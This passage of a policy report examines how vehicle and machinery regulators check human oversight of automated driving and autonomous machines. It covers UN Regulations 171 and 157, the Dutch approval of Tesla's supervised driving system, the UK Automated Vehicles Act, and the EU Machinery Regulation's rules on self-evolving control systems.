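These crashes show that if a system has to recognise its own failure, the driver may get no useful warning that its cameras are blocked or blinded, even when the problem builds up slowly enough for a person to respond. The driver can see fog through the windscreen but may not know how much it affects the cameras.

Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reported that the expanded visibility inquiry covers about 3.2 million vehicles. A separate investigation, opened in October 2025, covers 2.9 million vehicles and more than 50 reports of traffic-safety violations with Full Self-Driving. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reported in September that a member of Congress had asked the regulator to act against misuse of both systems.

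### Which designs help

The clearest experimental figures are for warnings. In the few studies that compared them, adding sound or vibration to a visual signal saved more than a second, or about 50 metres at 130 km/h. The review of 51 studies also found that takeover times were about 15 percent shorter with head-up displays, which project information into the driver's view of the road. However, a warning can only help if the system detects the problem in time. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for a louder one to have made a difference.

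Tracking a driver's eyes with cameras comes closer to measuring attention than checking for hands on the wheel. After the Tempe crash, Uber went back to two operators per car and installed cameras that track the eyes of the one in the driver's seat. If that operator looks away from the road for more than a few seconds, the system immediately warns the crew and notifies a supervisor, who checks the recording. Such a system could have caught the 26.5-second glance more than 20 minutes before the woman was hit. NTSB concluded that the cameras and the second operator begin to address the failures in oversight. This is a judgement about the design, not a measurement of how many hazards operators now miss, and an operator can still look at the road while thinking about something else.

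Escalating warnings and lockouts work over a longer period. A car might first show a message, then sound a tone, and after repeated warnings block the driver from turning the function on again. The lockout does little for a driver who is about to crash, but it stops people from habitually using the function without watching the road. The evidence from the Tesla recall doesn't separate the lockout's effect from that of the other changes, so it can't show how many crashes a lockout prevents.

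Practice helps too. Participants responded about a second faster the second time they had to take over. Uber added exercises in emergency manoeuvres to its training after the crash. Bainbridge suggested letting plant operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. But she advised against making a system fail more often to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it. The Spanish AI agency's "forced error" mode avoids much of this problem by keeping the planted errors in a test environment.

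Giving people more to check can also make performance worse. Bainbridge described a study in which this happened with a computer's help, because the operator made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer's as well. A rule that made a forklift driver confirm every detection on a screen could have a similar effect, because the driver would have to look away from the aisle.

### Drivers who are still driving

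Unlike the operator in Tempe, the trade unions' imagined forklift driver is steering, so looking down the aisle is part of the job. Bainbridge observed that people who control a process by hand notice unusual changes in the things they watch to control it. They may be as poor as anyone at noticing changes elsewhere.

This suggests that the driver is a reasonable backup when the system misses a pedestrian directly ahead, but a poor one when a small light shows that a side camera has failed. The manufacturer could instead have the truck sound a tone and limit its speed until someone cleans the camera. Drivers may also pay less attention once they trust the automatic braking. A manufacturer could test for this by comparing how often drivers look down the aisle before the system is installed and after several months of use.

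### Stop buttons and remote supervisors

Despite the evidence against passive monitoring, a stop button is useful for faults that people notice in time to reach it. Someone who sees a driverless truck scrape a rack can stop it without having watched it for the previous hour, and a worker who steps into the aisle has a strong reason to pay attention at that moment. The button does not replace the truck's own detection of people.

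A remote supervisor can be useful under similar conditions. Bainbridge considered manual shutdown workable when a process can safely run for several minutes while the operator finds out what is happening. She thought the response had to be automatic if a failure develops within seconds, and that nobody should build the process if a reliable automatic response was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. Where stopping is simple and cheap, she preferred automatic shutdown. For a warehouse forklift, that would usually mean that the truck slows down and stops automatically when its confidence is low, and the supervisor then decides whether it may continue. A car on a motorway is a harder case because stopping in a traffic lane creates a new danger.

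The supervisor also needs time to understand each situation. If each truck asked for help once every two hours and each request took four minutes to resolve, a supervisor with ten trucks would be busy for 20 minutes of every hour, and roughly a third of new requests would have to wait. With 30 trucks, the requests would fill the whole hour and a queue would build up. What a truck does while it waits matters more than the number of trucks per person. Waiting is harmless if every waiting truck is stationary in a safe place, but not if one of them is still moving and depends on the supervisor to stop it.

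Staffing also affects how well people supervise. Bainbridge wrote that monitoring can be very boring yet carry great responsibility, and she knew of a plant where operators switched to manual control at night unless managers were present. After the Tempe crash, Uber limited its operators to four hours in the driver's seat per shift. A warehouse company could rotate its supervisors between the control room and the floor, which would give them breaks from the screens and keep them familiar with the trucks they may have to stop.

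## How do vehicle regulators check oversight before approval?

Under vehicle rules, people's oversight tasks depend on how much of the driving is automated. UN Regulation 171 covers driver assistance, which the driver must supervise all the time. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself on a motorway but may signal the driver to take over. The EU's Regulation 2022/1426 covers vehicles that need no driver. The EU and other parties to a 1958 agreement use the UN regulations as shared technical rules for approving vehicles. All three regulations address much of what Article 14 covers, including stop controls, warnings and overreliance.

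### Driver assistance: Regulation 171

*UN Regulation No 171* (UNECE, 2024), from the UN commission that hosts negotiations on vehicle rules, took effect in September 2024. A set of amendments became binding on 26 September 2025 (United Nations, 2025). The times and forces given here are from the original text.

The car must monitor the driver's hands and eyes. If the hands leave the wheel, it must prompt the driver to put them back within five seconds, or within ten if it can confirm that the driver is watching the road. If the driver looks away, a longer sequence of steps begins. The table gives the latest time for each step at speeds above 10 km/h, and the distance the car has covered by then.

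| Time since the driver looked away | What the car must do | Distance at 50 km/h | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Ask the driver to look at the road | 69 m | 181 m |
| 8 seconds | Repeat the request more insistently, with sound or vibration | 111 m | 289 m |
| 13 seconds | Tell the driver to take control immediately | 181 m | 469 m |
| 18 seconds | Start bringing itself to a safe stop | 250 m | 650 m |

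A manufacturer may use shorter times, and the crash evidence suggests that it should. The operator in Tempe looked down six seconds before the impact, so a warning at the five-second limit would have left her one second. In nearly half of the Autopilot crashes that NHTSA could time, the hazard was visible for less than five seconds, so a driver who looked away just as it appeared could have crashed before the first compulsory warning. The sequence would have worked much better when the Tempe operator looked away earlier for 26.5 seconds, because the car would have started to stop before she looked up. The rule is therefore better at correcting habitual inattention than at preventing a crash when a driver looks away at the wrong moment.

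A driver might also try to pass the camera check with quick glances. A look at the road counts as renewed attention if it lasts long enough for the situation, with a minimum of 200 milliseconds. Manufacturers must also address repeated short glances away, for example by having the system require a longer look at the road or warn the driver immediately. If the car starts more than one emergency stop because the driver is not responding, the driver must lose access to the system until the next trip. UNECE acknowledges that such monitoring detects only physical signs and cannot directly assess whether the driver is concentrating on the road.

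The driver must be able to switch the system off at any time. Overriding its steering must take no more than 50 newtons of force on the wheel, roughly what it takes to lift five kilograms. If the driver brakes harder than the system does, the system stops controlling the speed until the driver turns that control back on. When the driver switches the system off, the car must not automatically switch to another mode that keeps steering or controlling the speed. This should make a car less likely to keep going with nobody steering, as happened in many of the Autopilot crashes. The system also must not suppress the automatic emergency braking, which Uber had switched off in its test car.

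### What the examiner does

The wording of each requirement in Regulation 171 indicates how an examiner can check it. If the system "shall" do something, the car must do it in every relevant test. If it "shall aim to" do something, such as avoid a collision with a detected road user, the examiner accepts that circumstances may sometimes prevent it, so one failed track test is not decisive. If it "shall be designed to" do something, such as keep the driver engaged, the examiner studies the design because a test would show little.

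The examination starts with the manufacturer's documents, which must describe the conditions in which the system works, what it can detect, and how it warns the driver when it reaches a limit. If the system cannot recognise one of its limits, such as glare on the cameras, the manufacturer must convince the authority that this does not make it unsafe. The authority's scepticism matters a great deal here, because NHTSA's inquiry into Full Self-Driving in poor visibility concerns the same weakness. The examiner then tests the car on a track and on public roads, and the manufacturer must monitor the system after sale.

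A test driver can check the driver monitoring by looking away, letting go of the wheel and timing the warnings. Because the driver is only acting, this tests the car and does not show whether an owner who has used the system for three months still notices when the car drifts towards a parked lorry. The manufacturer must show that drivers can correct the system's actions in time, but the examiner may see drivers' reaction time only as an assumed number in a document. The manufacturer must also provide clear information about the system, although UNECE points out that no authority can guarantee that drivers read or understand it.

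### Automated lane keeping: Regulation 157

Under Regulation 157, the car takes over the driving on motorway-type roads. Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* describes the system as in primary control. The regulation first allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, which suited traffic jams. An amendment raised the maximum to 130 km/h from January 2023, as GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* records.

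The driver may stop watching the road but must remain available. The car must detect at least two signs of availability, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls, within the previous 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns the driver, and if the driver does not react within 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand. It also issues one when it reaches the end of the conditions it can handle, or when the driver unfastens the seat belt. At that moment, the car must suspend whatever the driver was using its screens for, such as a film, according to the copy of the regulation on MarkLines, an automotive information site.

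If the driver does not respond to a transition demand, the car performs a fallback manoeuvre, usually a controlled stop with the hazard lights on. It must normally wait at least ten seconds after the demand before starting the manoeuvre, and it keeps driving in the meantime. The next table is based on a constant speed for those ten seconds, followed by braking at 4 m/s², the limit for a normal fallback stop.

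| Speed | Distance in 10 seconds | Stopping distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m |
| 100 km/h | 278 m | 96 m | 374 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

If the car can foresee an event, such as the end of the motorway, it must make the demand early enough to stop in time without help. At 130 km/h that means more than half a kilometre ahead. A camera probably can't recognise roadworks reliably at that distance, so the car would have to know about them from a map or a traffic message. After a severe failure the car may begin stopping immediately, so the driver cannot count on the full ten seconds.

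Ten seconds matches the time that earlier reviews judged sufficient for a fully distracted driver. Some drivers will still be slower, or asleep, so Regulation 157 requires the car to be able to stop without them. If they don't respond in time, the car stops in a traffic lane instead of continuing with nobody in control. This is much safer than relying on the driver as the only backup, but a stopped car is still dangerous on a busy motorway.

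The regulation does not rely on the driver in emergencies. Its original text, written for speeds up to 60 km/h, contains a formula for another vehicle that cuts in front. The car must avoid a collision if the time left before impact is greater than

*v*/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s,

where *v* is the difference in speed between the two vehicles. The first term is the time to impact at which braking at 6 m/s² would only just remove that difference. The 0.35 seconds allow for detection and for the brakes to build up force. If the car is doing 60 km/h and the other vehicle 40 km/h, the difference is 5.6 m/s and the limit is about 0.8 seconds, or a gap of 4.5 metres. No driver who is reading a book could respond to a transition demand in that time. Regulation 157 thus accepts the car industry's argument about speed for emergencies, while giving people a role in decisions that can wait ten seconds.

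The driver can override the system at any time, but the manufacturer must set a minimum force and duration for steering input to prevent accidental override. The system may also weaken or ignore an input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. Vehicle law therefore already addressed VDA's worry about drivers who interfere at the wrong moment, although only for this type of system.

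The technical service can test most of this without studying drivers, by sending another vehicle across the car's path, placing an obstacle in the lane, or triggering a transition demand and ignoring it. But the technician expects the demand, while a real driver may be reading an email when it comes, in the dark, on a wet road, with a lorry alongside.

### Vehicles without a driver: Regulation 2022/1426

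A driverless shuttle has nobody in the driver's seat to monitor, so the European Union left driver monitoring out of Regulation 2022/1426. Regulation 157 covers cars that hand control back to a driver. The EU still had to decide what would replace the driver. Marginal comments in a draft (European Commission, 2021) include a question about whether a transition demand belongs in rules for Levels 4 and 5, and a suggestion of a request to a control centre.

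The final regulation provides for an on-board operator or a remote intervention operator, if the manufacturer's safety concept includes one. These operators can activate or deactivate the system, request a safe stop, or confirm a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes while stationary. They may not drive the vehicle, which must keep driving itself, so a lost connection should never leave it moving without control. Passengers must also have a way to stop it.

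In practice, this limits human oversight to slow decisions. If a fallen branch blocks the lane, for example, the shuttle stops and the operator decides from the camera images whether it may go around. The operator has no part in the shuttle's response to a child running into the road. The regulation does not fix how many shuttles one operator may supervise. The manufacturer must cover the operators' work in its safety concept and operating manual, while member states can regulate the transport services that employ the operators.

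The examination focuses more on the manufacturer than it did under the older vehicle rules. The authority audits the manufacturer's safety management system, the procedures the company uses to find hazards, decide which risks to accept, control software changes and learn from incidents. The authority also assesses the safety concept and the credibility of any simulations, and has the vehicle tested on tracks and roads. After approval, the manufacturer must report serious incidents and periodic results.

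Tests alone would not be enough, because even a very long road test can find common faults but can't prove that fatal ones are rare enough. The regulation's indicative target is one death per ten million hours of operation. To show with 95 percent confidence that its vehicles meet this target, a company would need to test them for about 30 million hours without a death. That would take a hundred shuttles, running day and night, 34 years.

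The 2022 rules allowed approvals only for small series of vehicles, and the Commission promised in 2025 to relax this limit. The UN's vehicle forum has also worked on a global regulation for automated driving systems, with June 2026 as its target for adoption. Under the draft, the manufacturer would have to provide a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is safe enough for a stated use. Authorities would assess it together with the safety management system, test results and in-service reports. Parties to the 1958 agreement have six months to object before a UN regulation binds them, so a text adopted in June could not be in force by early December.

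### Which checks involve people?

| Check | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Track tests of braking and lane keeping | The machine only |
| A test driver looks away or ignores a transition demand | The machine's response to staged behaviour |
| Measurement of the force needed to override the steering | The machine, against an assumption about human strength |
| Review of manuals, screens and warning tones | The information on offer, but not whether users understand it |
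| Audit of the safety management system | The manufacturer's managers, engineers and procedures |
| In-service monitoring | The machine and its ordinary users together |

The checks before approval cover the company's staff fairly well but barely cover ordinary drivers. This gap matters little for a driverless shuttle, whose operators are employees who can be trained and tested, but it matters a lot for driver assistance, where the driver is the main protection against the system's mistakes. An authority can ask a manufacturer to run trials with ordinary owners.

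### RDW's approval of Tesla's system

On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the European version of the Tesla system that NHTSA has been investigating. The car steers, brakes and changes lanes on city streets and motorways. RDW stressed that it is a driver assistance system, that the driver remains responsible, and that the European software differs from the American. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be able to take over immediately. Sensors check their eyes and whether their hands are available, and the car temporarily locks out drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention.

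Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), described the main ways in which Tesla's system did not fully comply with Regulation 171. Some systems already let drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways, but Tesla wanted to allow this on other roads too. Its system can also match the speed of surrounding traffic when it cannot reliably determine the speed limit. Tesla needed some other exemptions because the rules were written for separate functions for tasks such as lane keeping, whereas Tesla uses a single system for the whole driving task.

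heise's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands* reported that the legal basis for the approval was Article 39 of the type-approval regulation. Article 39 allows regulators to approve new technology that conflicts with existing requirements if the manufacturer demonstrates at least equivalent safety and environmental protection. The approval is valid at first only in the country that grants it. Other member states may recognise it, and the Commission may authorise it for the whole EU after national representatives vote in the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles.

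### What RDW tested

The examination took more than 18 months. According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published in June, the authority carried out over 1,000 test runs of its own. Testing took more than 3,000 hours on tracks and public roads, including in busy city traffic and extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven with the system in Europe. It checked how Tesla had collected the data, and its experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis.

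At the time of the approval, Electrek (2026) reported that the wider programme had included more than 4,500 track scenarios and over 13,000 rides with customers. Tesla also submitted documents on more than 400 requirements. This is strong evidence that RDW examined the machine thoroughly. A customer's ride in a demonstration car is much weaker evidence of how the same person will supervise the system when driving home from work alone after six months.

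RDW judged equivalence by comparing data from test vehicles using the system with data from recent Teslas without it. Test drivers know that someone is collecting data, so they may pay closer attention than owners do. If so, the comparison would attribute some of the effect of their extra care to the system. RDW may have allowed for this, but outsiders cannot check because the authority treats much of the file as commercially sensitive. Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, reported that Tesla had asked to keep the safety file sealed.

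RDW's requirement that Tesla report every month instead of once a year partly makes up for the gap. By June, nearly 40,000 equipped cars had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands without what RDW called "any relevant incidents". As of late November, RDW still had not needed to intervene over a relevant incident, according to TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026).

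This record is encouraging, but it covers too little driving to measure the risk of death. If an event does not occur in 24 million kilometres, we can be about 95 percent confident that it happens less than once every 8 million kilometres. There are roughly five deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres on Dutch roads, so 24 million kilometres of ordinary driving would produce about 0.1 deaths on average. A system several times deadlier could easily have reached June without killing anyone. Near misses and late takeovers would be more informative because they are far more frequent.

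### The dispute over the evidence

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation in Brussels, wrote to RDW six days after the approval. ETSC's *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) asked for evidence that the system makes roads safer than compulsory features such as emergency braking already do. It also asked how much hands-off driving slows people's reactions, how the car detects that a driver's hands are free, and how RDW had assessed overreliance after weeks or months of use.

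The question about free hands matters because a driver may watch the road while holding a phone. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 18 metres during the average delay that Zhang and colleagues found for handheld devices. In its June explanation, RDW gave the number of test runs and kilometres but no reaction times.

RDW worded its conclusion about safety more cautiously in June than in April. It first described the system as "safer than other driver assistance systems" because of its strict monitoring of the driver, and later as "at least as safe". Article 39 requires only the second claim, which is also easier to defend.

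In the same month, Reuters reported that Tesla had given RDW and Swedish regulators its own published safety statistics, which ten of the 11 researchers Reuters consulted criticised. The Dutch infrastructure minister refused to pause or reopen the approval (Gore-Langton, *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*, 2026). RDW denied that Tesla had misled it (NL Times, *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data*, 2026). RDW's best defence is that it relied on European driving data and its own tests. If that is right, the disputed statistics may have had little influence on the decision, but publishing the comparison would be more convincing than a denial.

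### How other countries reacted

Traficom's June assessment is the most detailed public account by another authority. Traficom accepted that the system often makes safer decisions than a human driver and reacts faster in many situations, but also called monitoring and intervention by the driver the system's "primary means of risk management". These two findings are hard to reconcile when the system makes a sudden mistake. Traficom concluded that drivers must anticipate errors, because they may have to act before the car prompts them.

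A driver whose hands are off the wheel must first reach for it before steering, and it may already be turning. If this takes half a second, a car at 100 km/h travels another 14 metres, which can be enough to leave the lane on a bend. Traficom also looked at slippery roads, overtaking where hills and bends block the view, and the unusual steering wheel in some Tesla models, which may be harder to grip.

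Several countries objected to the speed settings. Drivers could let the car exceed the detected limit by up to 50 percent, whereas the original text of Regulation 171 forbids a default setting above the limit. In a 50 km/h zone, the car could have reached 75 km/h, which would increase its braking distance from 12 to 27 metres at a deceleration of 8 m/s². Tesla argued that a car that keeps strictly to the limit can disrupt traffic when others drive faster.

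In November, RDW approved changes that Tesla had requested. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports the new maximum speed margin, and the setting now returns to zero each time the car starts. RDW announced that the car and the manual would call the system Tesla Assisted Driving, which avoids the problem that NHTSA saw in the name "Autopilot". Drivers must now hold the wheel above 130 km/h, according to *Fini les excès de vitesse, Tesla met à jour son FSD* (San Vicente, 2026). This will rarely matter outside Germany, because few other EU countries allow higher speeds. The rule does not cover hands-off driving in towns, where pedestrians and cyclists are most at risk.

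Finland recognised the Dutch provisional approval of Tesla's driver-assistance system on 10 November but warned that snow, slush and dirt can interfere with the system, according to EconoTimes' *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System* (2026). Countries that recognise an approval do not have to repeat the tests, and Slovenia did not repeat them, according to The Next Web's *Slovenia becomes the sixth EU country to clear Tesla’s FSD*. The twelve recognitions should therefore not be counted as independent examinations, although some authorities, such as Finland's Traficom, studied the file closely.

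Jakobi gave that total in *Tesla Assisted Driving* on 2 December, when Italy was the latest country to join and Germany had not yet joined. The committee may vote on 15 December. Approval needs the support of at least 15 member states with 65 percent of the EU's population. The Commission has written that everyone involved thinks further technical changes are needed first. If the proposal fails, the national approvals lapse after six months.

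A positive vote would affect other manufacturers besides Tesla. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* explains that Article 40 would then oblige the Commission to start adapting the rules themselves, in this case by proposing amendments to Regulation 171. Traficom expects this to take about two years, after which any manufacturer could use the technology. ETSC objects that a committee would make this choice in private, with no formal way for road-safety groups to contribute. The objection is fair, because a general rule on whether drivers may let go of the wheel in towns deserves public evidence, even if an exemption for one product can reasonably depend on confidential test data.

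UN negotiators are also considering a more limited change. An April 2026 proposal, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), would let cars operate on motorway-like roads at up to 130 km/h without prompting drivers to hold the wheel. It would also add requirements for managing safety during use and clarify how examiners should assess algorithms that do not follow fixed rules and whose test results may be harder to repeat.

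### The United Kingdom's two categories

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 links the approval of a self-driving vehicle more directly to who is responsible for it. The government has aimed to have the full system running in the second half of 2027. Under the Act, every authorised vehicle must have a company that answers for how it drives. The Act also distinguishes journeys with a "user-in-charge" from journeys without one.

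A user-in-charge sits in the vehicle and can take control, much like the driver under Regulation 157, but is generally not criminally liable for how the vehicle drives itself. The user must respond to a transition demand, which must leave enough time to prepare. If the user does not respond, the vehicle must deal with this safely. On a journey without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator is responsible for overseeing the vehicle and dealing with problems such as a breakdown. The regulator can therefore examine the operator's staff and procedures as a condition of the licence, whereas EU vehicle approval leaves much of that to national law.

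Tesla's system would fit neither category. Under the Act, a vehicle does not drive autonomously if a person, whether behind the wheel or in a control room, has to monitor it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A vehicle that needs constant human attention to stay safe therefore cannot be authorised as self-driving, and the person in the driver's seat remains legally the driver.

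## How is oversight checked in machinery?

Like the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, EU machinery law does not let a driverless machine depend on a person's constant attention. Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), defines autonomous mobile machinery as machinery that ensures all its essential safety functions "without permanent interaction of an operator". A person may supervise remotely, but the machine must detect people and brake by itself.

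The omnibus did not change the regulation's start date of 20 January 2027, which EUROGIP confirmed in August 2026. The requirements in Annex III are mandatory, but a manufacturer that cannot fully meet one with current technology must come as close to it as possible.

### Stopping the machine

Most machines must have an emergency stop. People must be able to see the control clearly and reach it quickly, and it must halt the dangerous process as fast as possible without creating new risks. It must work in every operating mode, and releasing it must not restart the machine. Under Annex III, emergency stops are a backup to other safeguards and not a substitute for them, so a manufacturer cannot rely on one to make up for unreliable detection.

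Machinery law does not require an emergency stop on machines where it would not lessen the risk, for instance because it would not shorten the stopping time. This exception already explicitly addresses part of the car industry's worry about harmful interventions. Parliament proposed a broader exception for Article 14 of the AI Act, but the negotiators left it out.

The emergency-stop rule does not cover travelling. Annex III instead requires that a driver can slow down and stop the machine with a main control, normally the brake, and with an independent emergency control where safety requires one. A remote-controlled machine must stop automatically if the driver loses control of it, if it detects a fault in a safety-related part, or if an expected signal does not arrive in time. So a robot with a lifting arm would normally need an emergency stop for the arm, while the travelling rules govern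 how it stops driving.

### Control systems that learn

Annex III adds three duties for control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can work with varying degrees of autonomy. The system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. It must be able to record data on the decisions of its safety software, and the data must remain available for a year. It must also be possible "at all times" to correct the machine so that it stays safe.

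The record serves "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. In the trade unions' hypothetical near miss, the driver's safety representative would have no right under this clause to see the record and find out why the truck failed to brake. The representative would have to persuade the authority to request it within the year.

The duty to allow correction does not specify who must be able to correct the machine, or how quickly. An engineer who sends out a software update the next morning might satisfy it. The duty therefore protects the person on the warehouse floor less than a right to override the system would.

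For every machine, the manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions during the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. For example, a robot could learn to take a shorter route between two racks, but not to pass closer to people.

### What the machine tells people

The rules on ergonomics require manufacturers to keep operators' fatigue and stress as low as possible, partly by "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". This fits Bainbridge's finding that people cannot watch a nearly unchanging display for long. A manufacturer whose safety concept relied on a supervisor watching a screen all night would have trouble meeting this requirement.

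Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must also respond appropriately to people's words, gestures and movements, and must communicate to operators "what it is going to do and why". For example, a robot might project an arrow onto the floor before it turns and show the outline of the person it has stopped for. The regulation defines an operator as someone who runs, adjusts, cleans, repairs or moves the machine. A worker from another department who crosses the aisle is an "exposed person", and the duty to explain does not cover them.

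Where applicable, users must also be able to test the safety functions, and the manufacturer must supply any special equipment and describe any procedure the test requires. For example, a warehouse company could test the robot at the start of each shift by placing a dummy in its path.

### The remote supervisor

The 2006 directive was written for machines with drivers. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) acknowledged that the directive set no requirements for autonomous machines. The new regulation addresses this with a "supervisory function", which it defines as remote, non-permanent surveillance through a device that receives information or alerts and can give limited orders.

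The function must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of how the machine is operating and moving and whether it is safely positioned. It must also alert the supervisor to present or impending situations that are unforeseen or dangerous and require intervention. The machine must not be able to operate while the function is inactive, but the supervisor does not have to watch constantly.

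The supervisor can only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. The machine's control system must still perform the safety functions itself while it carries out such an order. If a supervisor sends a robot to a parking bay and a worker is standing in the way, the robot must stop for the worker.

One sentence lets the function accept the supervisor's commands, including the stop command, only while the supervisor can see the area and the protective devices are working. If manufacturers followed this literally, a supervisor whose video froze would lose the stop command just when it might be needed. The better design is a robot that stops by itself when it loses the connection or the picture. Other clauses support this design by requiring that a communication failure not lead to a hazardous situation.

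### How much of Article 14 is already there?

The table compares the abilities that Article 14 requires for human overseers with the closest rules in Annex III.

| Ability under Article 14 | Closest rule for machinery | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it | Information on remaining risks; a full view and alerts for remote supervisors | No equivalent view or alerts for a driver on board |
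| Remain aware of automation bias | Avoid lengthy monitoring; allow for foreseeable misuse | No mention of automation bias |
| Interpret the output correctly | Readable indicators; explanation of planned actions | Explanation only for self-evolving machines, and only to operators |
| Decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output | Deliberate start; correction of self-evolving machines | No general ability to override; only limited commands for supervisors |
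| Stop it in a safe state | Emergency stop, brakes, remote stop | Little or none, and machinery law is more detailed |

The European Trade Union Confederation's claim that the regulation has no equivalent AI-specific duties is therefore too broad for driverless machines. The supervisory function covers much of Article 14 of the AI Act and is stricter in some respects, since the machine cannot run without it. The claim does hold for automation bias, overriding an output, and training data. The manufacturer's technical file must, "where appropriate", describe the data used for sensor-controlled or autonomous machines, but no clause requires the data to be representative, whereas Article 10 of the AI Act does.

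The unions may be almost entirely right about their own example. A forklift with a driver on board does not need a supervisory function. The duties to record decisions, allow correction and explain planned actions apply only to self-evolving systems. If that phrase excludes software that stopped learning before sale, only the general rules for machines apply to the forklift's braking software. One of those rules requires that protective devices remain fully effective or give a stop command. This helps if a camera fails and the truck detects the failure, but not if a working camera films a colleague and the software fails to recognise a person.

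### Does "self-evolving" include a frozen model?

Two entries in Annex I, Part A require a notified body to assess "self-evolving" safety systems that use machine learning. One covers components sold separately, and the other covers systems built into a machine. If a notified body has already assessed a component, a machine's maker does not need a second certificate just because the machine contains that component.

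The regulation does not define "self-evolving". Engineers usually train a person-detection model on pictures before sale and then freeze its parameters. The question of whether such a model counts as self-evolving came up in April 2025 at a meeting of experts from governments, industry and trade unions, according to the minutes in the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025).

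CEMA, which represents agricultural machinery makers, argued that the phrase covers only AI that continues to learn after it enters service. If lawmakers had meant all AI, it said, they would have written "AI". The Commission replied that lawmakers introduced the phrase to deal with AI-based software, and that the test is whether people can predict the machine's action or reaction. CEMA called it nonsense to send even the most basic deterministic AI to an outside assessor. But it accepted outside assessment for machine-learning systems whose decisions nobody can predict, so its position was closer to the Commission's than it appeared.

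The Commission's test is ambiguous because "predictable" can mean two things. A frozen network is predictable in the sense that it will normally give the same answer if it receives exactly the same picture twice. But its engineers may be unable to predict how it will classify a worker carrying a large mirror. If the Commission meant the first sense, almost no frozen model would be covered. It probably meant the second, because its stated aim was to cover AI-based software.

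Several passages support CEMA's reading. "Self-evolving" naturally suggests a system that keeps changing. The risk assessment must cover hazards from an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour during its life, which fits a system that learns after sale much better than one that stays fixed. The Commission's 2021 proposal referred more broadly to machinery "embedding AI systems, which fulfil a safety function", whereas the final list uses narrower wording.

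The regulation's preamble favours the broader reading. In it, the European Union justified outside assessment by citing the systems' data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity, all of which a frozen model can have. The preamble excludes software that is "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen detector can no longer learn, but engineers trained it to recognise people instead of programming each rule, so it arguably meets only the first half of this description.

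Some testing organisations have adopted the broad reading. The Danish Technological Institute's *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions* gives a working definition that covers any machine-learning software that applies generalisations from data, whether it learns before or during use. The institute's certification arm is a notified body for such systems, and its example is a safety camera that detects people near robots. Cristal Standards' *Embracing a safety-first approach that addresses the inherent complexities of AI systems* (2025), an article from the testing company Intertek, reaches the same conclusion and notes that the vast majority of AI systems in use are frozen. The two entries in Part A would therefore apply to very few products on the narrow reading.

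These organisations would gain business under the broad reading, and manufacturers would save money under the narrow one. The broad reading still seems somewhat more convincing, because the dangers that lawmakers named remain after training ends. A manufacturer would be wise to plan for it, but the wording supports the narrow reading enough that a court could adopt it.

The Commission told the experts it could consider adding its interpretation to a revised guide to the regulation. It planned to finish the guide by 20 January 2027 and was willing to release sections earlier once the drafting group agreed on them. The guide can offer examples and good practice, but only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

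### When does an outsider examine the AI?

The practical result depends on what the phrase means and how the manufacturer sells the software. The table shows what happens to a frozen model that detects people.

| How the manufacturer sells it | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| As a separate detection device | Notified body compulsory | Notified body needed unless standards cover every relevant requirement |
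| Built into a mobile robot | Notified body compulsory for the AI system | Manufacturer assesses it alone |

Even on the narrow reading, the separate device falls under Part B, and its maker would probably lack the standards needed to assess it without an outside body. EUROGIP reported in August 2026 that machinery had no harmonised standards on AI yet. At the 2025 meeting, the Commission confirmed that manufacturers still need the outside assessment when a standard is late.

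Part B has no matching entry for detection software built into a machine. On the narrow reading, a robot maker that develops its own frozen model can therefore sign the declaration of conformity even if no one outside the company has examined the model. The same software in a separate camera would probably need an outside examination. This difference seems to have no safety reason, since missing a pedestrian is just as dangerous in either case.

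The narrow reading would also affect the AI requirements that the Commission must add to the regulation. The omnibus limits these to AI that is high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act. That status depends on whether the product needs an outside assessment. The Commission told the experts that AI in the two Part A entries is high-risk, but left open whether AI is also high-risk if it needs a notified body only because standards are missing. A robot maker that successfully argued for the narrow reading could therefore avoid both the examination and the new oversight requirements.

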